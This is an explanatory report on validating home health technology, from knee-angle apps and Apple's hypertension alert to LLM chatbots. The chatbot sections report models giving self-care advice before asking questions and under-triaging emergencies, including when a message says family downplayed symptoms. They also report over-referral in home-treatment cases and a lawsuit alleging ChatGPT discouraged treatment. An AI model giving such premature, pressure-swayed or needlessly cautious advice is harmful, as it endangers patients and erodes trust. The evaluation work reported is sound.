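The IMDRF begins with valid clinical association, meaning accepted science or other evidence that links the kind of output to the condition. A maker may be able to establish this from published research without testing its own product. Analytical validation checks whether the software processes its input correctly. This includes checking the software against its specification, which mostly falls under verification in V3. The IMDRF scheme does not separately cover the sensor. Clinical validation tests whether using the output achieves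 the intended purpose in the target population.

| Question about the knee app | V3, with the usability addition | IMDRF |
|---|---|---|
| Does the phone record good video? | Verification | No separate step |
| Can patients set it up and use it? | Usability validation | No separate step |
| Does the software get the angle right? | Analytical validation | Analytical validation |
| Is knee bend related to recovery? | Part of clinical validation | Valid clinical association |
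| Does a pass identify patients who are ready for harder exercises? | Clinical validation | Clinical validation |
| Do patients recover better with the app? | A separate question, clinical utility | Can form part of clinical validation |

The last row, clinical benefit, matters most. It means that using the tool improves patients' health, and Goldsack and colleagues do not include it in V3. The IMDRF defines a "clinically meaningful" output by its positive impact on health, but lets makers specify that impact as an outcome such as a diagnosis or a prediction of risk. A maker could therefore call a product clinically validated either because it improved patients' health or because it correctly diagnosed patients or predicted their risk.

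Researchers also treat the two as the same. *Quality of Evidence in Remote Monitoring of Patients With Liver Cirrhosis* (2026) applies the extended V3 framework but describes the clinical validation step as determining whether a technology brings meaningful clinical benefits, which V3 does not require. The knee app could identify every patient who is ready for harder exercises and still not help them, if they would have moved on at the same time with a leaflet. Only a trial that compares patients with and without the app can show whether it helps.

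The FDA issued the IMDRF scheme as guidance in 2017 and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). European Commission guidance on clinical evidence for device software draws on the same IMDRF document.

### A pass mark of 90 degrees

Even a modest measurement error can make an instruction unreliable. Suppose the app moves a patient on to harder exercises once it measures her knee bend at 90 degrees or more, and her knee actually bends to 85. Suppose also that the app's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, which would be good by the standards of the phone studies described earlier.

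She passes by mistake only if the reading is at least 5 degrees too high, which is one standard deviation. About 16% of values on a bell curve are at least that far above the average, so about one reading in six wrongly passes her.

Suppose the app also reads 4 degrees too high on average, a smaller bias than the roughly 6 degrees Yue and colleagues found in moving knees. Her readings now centre on 89 degrees, so an upward random error of 1 degree is enough to pass, and the chance of a wrong pass rises to about 42%.

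The app's rule for repeated readings can do more harm than the bias. Suppose she measures her knee once a day for a week, and the app moves her to harder exercises the first time a reading reaches 90. She stays on the easier exercises only if all seven readings are below 90. Without any bias, the chance of that is 0.84 to the seventh power, or about 0.30. The rule therefore moves her on wrongly about 70% of the time, although each reading is as accurate as before. An app that averaged the seven readings would almost never make this mistake.

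| Rule for a knee that bends to 85° | Wrong passes, no bias | Wrong passes, +4° bias |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 16% | 42% |
| First pass in seven daily readings | 70% | 98% |
| Average of seven readings | 0.4% | 30% |

Averaging removes most of the random error but leaves the bias. These figures also assume that each day's error is independent, which is unlikely at home. A patient who props her phone in the same bad spot every morning will repeat much of the same error, so the average of seven readings will be closer in accuracy to a single reading. With no overall bias, the first-pass rule would probably fail between 16% and 70% of the time in practice.

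The maker could raise the pass mark to 95 degrees. A single unbiased reading would then wrongly pass a knee that had reached only 85 degrees just 2% of the time. But it would pass a patient who had really reached 90 degrees only 16% of the time, so the app would hold most such patients back. Whether it is worse to start harder exercises too early or too late is a clinical question.

### Real improvement and random error

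Many apps also show progress, which means comparing two readings, each with its own error. If both have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that would contain 95% of the differences if the knee had not changed at all:

1.96 × √2 × 5° ≈ 14°

The minimal detectable change is the smallest change that random error alone is unlikely to produce. If a patient's reading rises from 75 to 85 degrees in a week, she may well have improved, but random error alone could also produce a 10-degree rise. A constant bias doesn't affect the size of the change, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the other.

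The phones in real studies may do worse. In the *Rehabi* pilot, the limits of agreement for patients with knee replacements were −13 to +15 degrees, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 degrees. If all of that variation were random from one reading to the next, the minimal detectable change would be about 20 degrees. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the variation came from the doctors' goniometer readings and some was probably an error that stayed the same for each patient.

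The smallest change that matters to patients is a separate quantity that does not depend on the phone. Researchers often estimate it from how much the measurement changed in patients who say they feel slightly better. The result can differ between groups of patients, and the FDA notes that age and other illnesses may affect what counts as a meaningful change.

Suppose the smallest increase in bend that patients notice is 8 degrees. An app with a minimal detectable change of 14 degrees could not reliably confirm that improvement. If the app averaged four independent readings on each occasion, its minimal detectable change would fall to about 7 degrees, which is just enough. A laboratory system that detects changes of 2 degrees would also pick up changes too small to matter to patients, and its users might be encouraged or worried by them.

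The knee also varies. A joint may be stiffer in the morning than in the afternoon, so a patient who measured her knee on Monday morning and Friday evening could see a real change that reflects the time of day rather than recovery. The FDA advises developers to study how much a measurement varies when the disease has not changed.

### Apple's hypertension notification

Blood pressure tools have better published evidence than knee apps on how often a yes-or-no output is right. Apple, for example, published the full counts for its hypertension notification, which the FDA cleared in September 2025.

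Apple's watch feature looks for signs of hypertension (lasting high blood pressure) without measuring blood pressure itself. A light sensor records changes in blood volume under the skin in 60-second samples, taken roughly every two hours while the wearer sits still. Software scores each sample for these signs, averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold. Apple intends the feature for people aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension.

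*Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch* (Apple, 2025) describes a validation study in which people wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an arm cuff. Apple counted an average cuff reading of 130/80 mmHg or more as hypertension. Of the 2,229 people enrolled, 1,863 provided enough data.

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
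| Alert | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| No alert | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 241 of 585, or 41.2%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 1,179 of 1,278, or 92.3%. Calculating either one requires knowing who has the condition, but wearers don't know whether they have it.

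The wearer knows only whether she got an alert, so she needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 71% (241 of 340). The negative predictive value is the share of people without an alert who don't have hypertension, which was 77% (1,179 of 1,523). Since 31% of everyone in the study had hypertension, a month without an alert lowered the probability that a person had it only from 31% to 23%.

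Apple deliberately set the threshold to keep false alarms low. According to the PMDA, Japan's device regulator, Apple was aiming for a sensitivity of only 30%. That choice is defensible for an unrequested alert on a watch that millions of people wear, but it meant that the watch missed 130 of the 281 people with stage 2 hypertension, the more serious kind.

Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition. In a letter in the medical journal JAMA, Jordana Cohen and colleagues applied the feature's sensitivity and specificity to US survey data. The results, as reported by University of Utah Health (2026), differ greatly by age. For adults under 30 without a diagnosis, the probability of having hypertension is 14%. It rises to 47% after an alert and falls to 10% without one. For those aged 60 or over without a diagnosis, the probability is 45%, rising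 to 81% after an alert and falling only to 34% without one.

Of 1,000 older adults, about 450 would have hypertension. The watch would alert 185 of them and miss 265. Of the 550 without hypertension, 42 would get a false alarm and 508 would get no alert. So 773 people would get no alert, and about a third of them (265) would have hypertension. An older person who gets no alert is more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a typical person under 30 who has never worn the watch.

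These age figures match what the overall sensitivity and specificity would give, but the feature was more sensitive in people over 60 and gave them more false alarms. The true risk for an older person without an alert may therefore be slightly below 34%, which would still be far too high for the lack of an alert to count as an all-clear. Apple tells users during setup that the feature will not alert everyone with hypertension, and its FDA documents carry the same warning.

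The same reasoning applies to the knee app. Suppose 100 patients have knees that bend to 85 degrees and another 100 have knees that bend to 95. With a pass mark of 90 and the unbiased app described above, 16 of the first group and 84 of the second pass, so 16% of passes are wrong. Early in recovery, 180 of the 200 might have knees that bend to 85 degrees and 20 to 95. About 29 patients would then pass wrongly and 17 correctly, so 63% of passes would be wrong even though the app's accuracy has not changed.

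Apple also has evidence on repeated testing from a two-year study, described in the FDA's clearance documents (2025), in which 187 people without hypertension went through six separate 30-day windows. If false alarms were independent, a specificity of 92.3% per window would leave only about 62% of these people without a false alarm after six windows. The actual figure was 86.4%, after adjustment for differences between the two studies. Most people who got a false alarm got it in the first month, which suggests that the software tends to give false alarms to the same people. As a result, fewer people get one over repeated windows. But if missed cases also repeat, someone whose hypertension the watch misses once may go on being missed, and a year without alerts would be much less reassuring than it seems.

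### The Instant Blood Pressure app

Instant Blood Pressure was an iPhone app marketed as a way to measure blood pressure without a cuff. Users took a reading by holding the phone against the chest with a finger over the camera. It went on sale in 2014 and spent months among the best-selling iPhone apps before it was withdrawn in 2015.

*Validation of the Instant Blood Pressure Smartphone App* (Plante, Urrea and colleagues, 2016) compared the app with a validated cuff monitor in 85 adults. The app's upper (systolic) readings were off by an average of 12 points and its lower (diastolic) readings by 10. Its sensitivity for high blood pressure was 22%, so nearly four in five people whose pressure was high got a reading below the high range. Its specificity was 92%, about the same as that of Apple's feature.

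This is a clear historical case of false reassurance. A user with dangerously high blood pressure could see a normal number on the app and decide not to see a doctor or take a pill. Apple's feature also misses most cases, but it shows no reading and is silent by default, which is probably less persuasive than a normal-looking number.

In December 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with the app's maker, Aura Labs. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed the app was as accurate as a cuff. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without scientific evidence and imposed a judgment of nearly $600,000, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay.

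The app tended to read high pressures too low and low pressures too high. These errors partly cancel out in an average, so the average error would not have revealed the whole problem. Other cuffless devices have shown a similar pattern. *Smartwatches in healthcare medicine* (2023) describes a study of 40 patients in which a Samsung watch, calibrated at the start, read too high at pressures up to 140 and too low above that. Such errors make readings look closer to normal in the people who most need a warning.

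### Imperfect references

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that the reference measurement is correct, but reference measurements have errors too. *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* (Bakker, McClenahan and colleagues, 2025) ranks reference measures in this order of preference: objective recordings that researchers can analyse again later, measurements by a trained professional, and patients' own reports. Laboratory motion capture therefore ranks above a goniometer. However, Goldsack and colleagues warn that the person operating a motion capture system can introduce substantial errors.

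A poor reference can make a tool look worse than it is. If the phone's errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the goniometer's have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the differences between their readings will have a standard deviation of √(25 + 16), or 6.4 degrees. Attributing all of that to the phone would overstate its error by more than a quarter.

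Errors that the tool and the reference share make the tool look more accurate than it is, as when Yue and colleagues' raters worked from the same two-dimensional video as the software. Goldsack and colleagues describe a related problem. When companies test each new model against the previous one, small errors can build up over several generations.

For some outputs, such as whether a knee is ready for harder exercises, no reference measurement exists. Bakker and colleagues suggest developing a new comparison in advance, such as a professional's rating from video, or, if that isn't possible, using several indirect measures together. The knee app's maker might ask physiotherapists to judge readiness without seeing the app's reading. Physiotherapists would not always agree, so a comparison with only one would partly reflect that person's habits.

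Even with a good instrument, someone has to choose the threshold that defines the condition, and that choice affects how accurate the instrument appears. In Apple's data, counting only stage 2 hypertension (an average of 135/85 or more) as the condition would raise the watch's sensitivity from 41% to 54% and lower the share of alerts that are right from 71% to 44%, with the same people, watch and alerts.

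### Testing on the wrong patients

Goldsack and colleagues describe a step counter trained on healthy college athletes. It may work well in other fit people, but it is unlikely to count correctly for someone with nerve damage or an unusual gait. Whether old evidence applies to a new group is a scientific judgement, and researchers will often need to test again.

Cynthia Fisher, an FDA statistician, told a public meeting on 27 August 2026 that this is one of the most common faults in the trial plans her agency reviews. She said companies often submit algorithms validated in healthy volunteers, or leave whole age groups or levels of severity out of the training data (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*). The same objection would apply to most of the camera studies of the knee if a maker used them to support an app for people recovering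 from surgery.

A tool also looks more accurate when a study recruits only people with clear-cut conditions. Apple's feature detected 54% of stage 2 hypertension cases but only 30% of stage 1 cases. It correctly did not flag 95% of people with normal blood pressure, but this fell to 83% among those with slightly raised pressure. A study that recruited only normal and stage 2 participants would have reported a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 95%, much better than the published results. Similarly, a knee app could be excellent at distinguishing healthy students from patients two weeks after surgery but poor at identifying which patients should progress.

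Missing data can skew the sample after recruitment. Fisher urged researchers to ask how much data is missing, from whom, when and why. In Apple's study, 16% of participants were excluded from the main analysis. Apple's published percentages imply exclusion rates of about 30% for Black participants and about a third for people with the darkest skin tones. These estimates are tentative because Apple's table contains at least one mistake, with percentages for women that imply more women in the analysis than in the whole study. Apple attributes the exclusions as a whole to too little watch or cuff data, or major departures from the study plan. Among the participants who remained, Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by race or skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and other factors.

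Where a tool is tested also matters. If a tool will be used remotely, the FDA recommends comparing its remote readings with readings from the same tool in a clinic, and explaining any differences. For the knee app, researchers could do this cheaply by asking patients to film themselves at home in the morning and again at the clinic that afternoon, although some of the difference would come from the knee loosening up during the day.

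### Clearance and validation

The FDA clears many devices by finding them "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For Apple's feature, the comparison device was hospital software that looks for a heart muscle disease in electrical recordings of the heart. According to Apple's summary in the clearance documents, its clinical study aimed to demonstrate "clinical benefits measured by subject level sensitivity and specificity". These measures are evidence of clinical validity, as this report uses the term. The study did not test whether people who received alerts got treatment or had fewer strokes.

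Fisher warned in August that companies also confuse clearance with the validity of an endpoint, the outcome a trial uses to judge whether a treatment works. Clearance, Fisher said, establishes only that a device measures something accurately under the conditions covered by the submission. It does not show that the measurement is a sound basis for judging a treatment in other patients or for another purpose. Researchers can also use a device in a trial without clearance. The device and the endpoint each need separate evidence, and evidence from one trial applies to another only if the patients are similar enough.

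Fisher was talking about drug trials, but the distinction also applies to apps that patients use without a clinician. If the FDA had cleared the knee app to display an angle to a physiotherapist, the clearance would support the 85-degree reading, within the maker's reported error. The instruction to "progress" would need separate evidence that patients who follow it do well.

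## How a reading becomes advice and what patients do with it

Suppose the knee app has measured the 85 degrees correctly. To tell the patient what to do next, its software can compare the number with a fixed threshold, score her whole movement with a model trained on examples, or generate advice in conversation. Many products combine these methods.

### Fixed thresholds

A threshold rule converts a few numbers, such as a joint angle, a count of repetitions or a pain score, into an instruction that someone chose in advance. For example, a rule might advance the patient to harder exercises if her knee bends to 90 degrees and her pain is no more than 3 out of 10, and stop the exercises if her pain reaches 7. Physiotherapists can read such a rule and object to it, and the same numbers always produce the same instruction.

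Apart from errors near the pass mark, a rule can fail because it ignores everything its author did not think to measure. Suppose a stroke patient has to raise her weak arm sideways until it is level, and an app measures the arm's angle from the vertical. She lifts the arm only 70 degrees from her body but leans her trunk 20 degrees the other way. The arm is now level, so the app counts a good repetition, which encourages her to keep leaning. Measuring the arm against her trunk would give the true 70 degrees, but she could still compensate by hitching her shoulder, and the app would need another rule to detect that.

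### Kaia's Motion Coach

Biebl, Rykala and colleagues (2021), in *App-Based Feedback for Rehabilitation Exercise Correction*, tested how well rules of this kind match a physiotherapist's judgement. They studied Motion Coach, an app from the German company Kaia Health that corrects exercises while the patient does them. The app used pose estimation to find the patient's joints, then checked position and timing against fixed rules. Kaia staff with medical, physiotherapy or sports science training wrote the rules, which were the same for every user. If a patient broke several rules at once, the app chose which correction to give based on the risk of injury.

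The researchers recruited 24 patients with arthritis of the knee or hip, aged 68 on average, at a university hospital in Munich. Each patient did six exercises in front of an iPad while two physiotherapists watched without knowing what the app was telling the patient. The app and the physiotherapists each judged whether each of 23 parts of the exercises needed correcting, which gave 552 judgements to compare.

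The app agreed with the physiotherapists 82.8% of the time, and they agreed with each other 83.3% of the time. Chance accounts for much of both figures. Each physiotherapist passed about 70% of the segments, so they would have agreed on roughly 58% if they had passed that share at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Kappa was 0.61 between the physiotherapists, and 0.55 and 0.63 between the app and each of them.

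On these numbers, the app agreed with a physiotherapist about as well as a second physiotherapist would. The full counts are more useful to a patient.

| Physiotherapists' judgement | Segments | App gave a correction | App gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wanted a correction | 122 | 97 (80%) | 25 (20%) |
| Neither wanted a correction | 338 | 24 (7%) | 314 (93%) |
| They disagreed | 92 | 41 (45%) | 51 (55%) |

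The app missed 25 faults, one in five of those that both physiotherapists saw. Of its 162 corrections, 24 (15%) were for movements that both had judged acceptable. The paper does not report how dangerous the missed faults were.

The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the 552 judgements came from 24 people and the published uncertainty ranges treat each judgement as independent. Twenty of the patients were women, and the hospital study excluded people with severe osteoporosis or badly stiffened joints. At least one author was affiliated with Kaia Health. The study is five years old, and the current app may perform differently.

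### Phone feedback on leaning

Biebl and colleagues did not measure whether patients moved better after a correction. *Smartphone-based real-time feedback to suppress trunk compensation for unsupervised upper limb rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this in patients with one-sided weakness from a stroke or brain tumour.

Patients sat at a board and slid a handle across it to trace shapes. The board recorded only the hand's movement, so it could not detect when a patient reached a distant target by leaning forward instead of straightening the elbow. A phone facing the patient tracked the shoulders. The patient first sat upright for ten seconds to set a reference posture. The software then measured how far the shoulders moved toward or away from the camera and how far they turned from that posture. It coloured the picture green, yellow or red and sounded an alert based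 on the previous five seconds.

The thresholds came from a separate group of 16 patients. The researchers coloured the middle half of that group's readings green and the most extreme tenth red. A green reading is therefore typical of those 16 people, who had similar disabilities, but not necessarily safe or healthy.

They then randomly assigned 55 patients to do the tasks with feedback (27) or without it (28). With feedback, the shoulder on the weak side travelled 9.9 metres on average, 38% less than the 15.9 metres without it. The farthest forward lean fell less, from 22.4 to 18.9 centimetres. The 38% may overstate the benefit because total distance depends partly on time, and patients with feedback finished the most complex task in 17 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the others.

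The results also show how software can reward the wrong movement. In one task, patients without feedback moved the hand along a slightly shorter path than those with it (0.94 metres against 1.04), but as a group they leaned more. A program that scored only hand movement would have rated them as more efficient.

Patients did not always respond to the alerts. Kim and colleagues report a correction rate of 0.37 on the weak side, about three-quarters of the rate on the other side. They describe this rate as the share of alerts after which the patient returned to the normal zone, but their formula also counts moves from red to yellow and divides by the number of video frames in red. This makes it hard to tell how many alerts patients obeyed.

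Neither study could show whether automatic corrections prevent harm or cause it. Physiotherapists watched the Kaia patients, and an occupational therapist supervised Kim and colleagues' single session in a hospital therapy room, although the paper's title includes the word "unsupervised". Neither team followed patients afterwards, so the results would not include shoulder pain that began a week later. Less leaning may not be the right goal for everyone, because a patient with a very weak arm may need to lean to do the task at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed threshold may not suit all patients.

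### Learned scores

A learned model takes the whole movement, usually as joint positions in every frame, and returns a score or a label such as "good". Developers train it on recordings that therapists have rated, or on demonstrations of the exercise done well. Learning from examples should help with faults that are hard to define as rules, such as jerky or hesitant movement.

The model may learn features of its examples that have nothing to do with how well an exercise is done. If most of the good examples show healthy people moving briskly, a patient who lowers her leg slowly, as her therapist told her to, may get a low score. She would see the score but not the reason for it, and might speed up to raise her score.

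There seems to be little published evidence for such scores in patients. Biebl and colleagues cite a study of 19 people with joint, muscle or neurological problems in which several models scored exercises from depth-camera recordings. The scores correlated with expert judgement at 0.60 in the clinical group, so they accounted for only about 36% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The scores may be even less accurate for a new patient, as happened with the webcam software for stroke survivors described earlier.

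### Generated conversation

A chat assistant takes what the patient types, sometimes along with readings from a watch or an app. A large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text, then generates a reply that can mix explanation, advice, warnings and questions. The assistant can respond to problems no one wrote a rule for, such as a knee that has felt hot since Tuesday. But it relies on what the patient mentions, and it may give advice before finding out what she left out.

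*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four invented cases. In one, the patient first says that her leg is sore and she may have pulled it. Her later messages mention a swollen calf after a long journey, hormonal contraception, and a plan to massage the leg and go to work. Together these suggest a blood clot. All three models included advice for a strained muscle in their first reply, before asking anything about clots. Leg surgery also raises the risk of a clot, so the knee patient could easily type the same opening message.

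Across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question in 9 of 12 conversations. This fell to 0 of 12 after Hua and colleagues added a short general instruction to ask first, challenge risky plans and summarise the case for a clinician. Even so, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines at the start of a case in which the patient was vomiting and had skipped her insulin.

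Early advice is not always dangerous. Even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans once the patient had stated them. The researchers ran each case once per model and condition, with no real patients. Their results are good evidence that the problem exists and that its size depends partly on how a developer sets up the model, but they cannot show how often it happens.

A larger study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 performs triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases,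 its advice shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the message mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms.

The same tool recommended too much care in 65% of cases that needed only home treatment, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Other ChatGPT versions have a similar tendency. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study with 13 cases suited to self-treatment, and at least one model got each case wrong in at least one run. Most of the versions never recommended self-treatment. A patient who learns that the assistant nearly always recommends a doctor has less reason to follow that advice when she really needs one.

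*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three recent models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 had the best triage results, but all three models underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors.

### The patient as operator

At home the patient chooses the tool, sets it up and interprets the result, often while tired or in pain.

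The tool may not suit the patient using it. Kim and colleagues excluded 21 of the 92 people they assessed after a specialist found that they had severe muscle stiffness in the arm or could not do the tasks alone. An app can ask screening questions instead, but a patient who badly wants to recover may answer them optimistically.

Patients have trouble setting up the equipment even with help nearby. Those in Kim and colleagues' study had difficulty aligning their starting position, and the phone sometimes blocked their view of the board's screen. Their lowest rating, 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, was for whether the system was suitable for using by themselves. If a patient shifts in her chair after the ten-second calibration, the software can mistake her new position for leaning, or miss real leaning.

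Patients can also misread the output. If the knee app displays only the word "progress", one patient may take it as an instruction to start harder exercises and another as praise. *CARE-Bench* describes long replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving a worried reader to decide which part applies. It cites a national assessment in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. Hua and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT answered a message about vomiting with advice on fluids and bland food, and asked about serious medical conditions only at the end. A patient who felt ill might stop reading before then.

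Over-trust is harder to observe, because people who follow wrong advice may never find out that it was wrong. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Among participants, 27% agreed that inaccurate advice about chest pain was accurate, and another 31% were neutral. For inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, so a line advising users to consult a doctor is weak protection. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it, and participants reported only what they would do.

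Some people act on such advice when they are seriously ill. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in July 2026, in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The article also cites a March poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

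Patients may also understand a warning but not follow it. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes a user who was reluctant to follow ChatGPT's advice to go to the emergency room because the visit might complicate a workers' compensation claim, a concern that clearer wording would not have removed. A knee patient who wants to get back to work may be similarly reluctant to follow an instruction to stop.

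### The Oxford trial of chatbots and their users

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford provides the best measurement of how much goes wrong between software and user. The trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

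The researchers assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
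|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition (1.76 times) and was about as good at choosing the level of care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

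The models identified the right condition about 26 percentage points less often when talking with people than when working alone. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers, even though the right condition had already appeared on the screen.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

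The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss probably has more to do with how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

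Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people found hard. A maker that tests its chat assistant only on simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

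The participants were not ill, and each earned £2.25. Real patients know their own symptoms better and care more about the answer, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so their results could be better or worse. The models were already old when the trial came out, but the Oxford team replied in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems used for triage suggest the same problems remain. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on tests of models alone, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and real users.

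Later studies with real users have addressed easier questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people preferred a chatbot that asked for context to one that rarely did. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered by Google to 5,960 US adults, that compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for an appointment. People who used the purpose-built versions were more likely to feel prepared, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. Both results support designing chatbots to ask questions, but neither study measured whether users recognised an emergency or chose the right care.

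There is some evidence that software can improve that choice. In work by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, users of a dedicated symptom-assessment platform became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. Such platforms usually lead users through set questions, which may avoid much of the information loss in the Oxford trial.

### Testing whether people can use a tool

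Makers look for these failures with usability studies. In a formative study, researchers watch a few people try an early version, and the maker fixes what goes wrong and tests again. For the knee app, the researchers might give people a phone and a chair and see where they put them.

A summative study tests the finished product. Representative users try it in realistic conditions, with only the instructions and training that real buyers would get. The researchers concentrate on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as noticing and obeying "stop" in the knee app. When someone fails, the researchers ask what that person saw and thought, because the fix depends on the cause.

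These studies are small. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommended at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If 10% of patients would misread "stop", a study of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If 1% would, the chance is 14%. Even when all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. A study of this size can find common design faults but cannot show that serious mistakes are rare among 100,000 users.

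Makers can borrow other methods used to test over-the-counter medicines, which people also buy without a clinician's advice. In a label comprehension study, participants read the packaging and answer questions about invented cases, such as whether someone with a certain illness should take the product. Researchers deliberately include people who read poorly. In a self-selection study, participants decide whether the product is right for them, and researchers check each decision against a clinician's assessment or medical records.

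These studies can give different results. A patient may correctly answer that people with a hot, swollen knee should not use the app, then decide that her own knee is only a little warm. A self-selection study of the knee app would need to include many unsuitable people, because if 95 of 100 participants were suitable and everyone chose to use the app, 95% of the decisions would be correct even though the screening had stopped none of the five unsuitable people.

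US rules already require makers of over-the-counter software that analyses heart recordings to show that people can use it from the labelling alone, interpret the result correctly and understand when to seek care. An equivalent test for the knee app would involve showing patients each of its messages and asking what they would do next.

Only a trial in real homes can show what patients do. Researchers would give patients the app as a customer gets it, without a training visit, and record how many obtain a usable reading, where they put the phone and how they respond to each message. The app's logs are not enough, because they can record that "stop" appeared on the screen but not whether the patient stopped. The trial should also last for weeks, because people get careless with familiar equipment. Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether patients would keep using their system at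 home.

### Guidance and standards for home use

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (August 2026 edition), the FDA's main guidance on usability, advises makers on designing devices that are safe and effective for the intended users, uses and places of use. The FDA has long asked makers to identify who will use the device and where, work out which mistakes could cause harm, change the design to prevent them, and test the result with users.

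A separate FDA (2026) guidance, published on 29 May, covers how much of this evidence a maker must submit. The FDA had requested such information for years, but Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that makers could not always tell which devices needed user testing. The guidance sorts submissions into three categories by risk. DiAngelo reports in *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system* that it also adds considerations about user interface complexity.

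In *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use* (2014), the FDA asks makers to plan for poor lighting, noise, damp, children, pets and unreliable power, and for users with limited sight, strength, memory or training. The guidance also covers instructions, including what to do in an emergency. A camera app designed with this guidance in mind would not assume that the user has a plain wall and two metres of clear floor.

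IEC 60601-1-11, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical equipment used at home, deals mainly with hardware. Equipment normally has to work between 5 and 40 °C and at 15% to 90% humidity, survive knocks and dripping water, and stay electrically safe without relying on a properly earthed socket. The instructions supplied with it must make sense to a lay person. A purpose-made motion sensor may fall under the standard, but an app on the patient's own phone generally does not, because it is not electrical equipment. The phone may therefore never have passed the tests that a dedicated medical device would.

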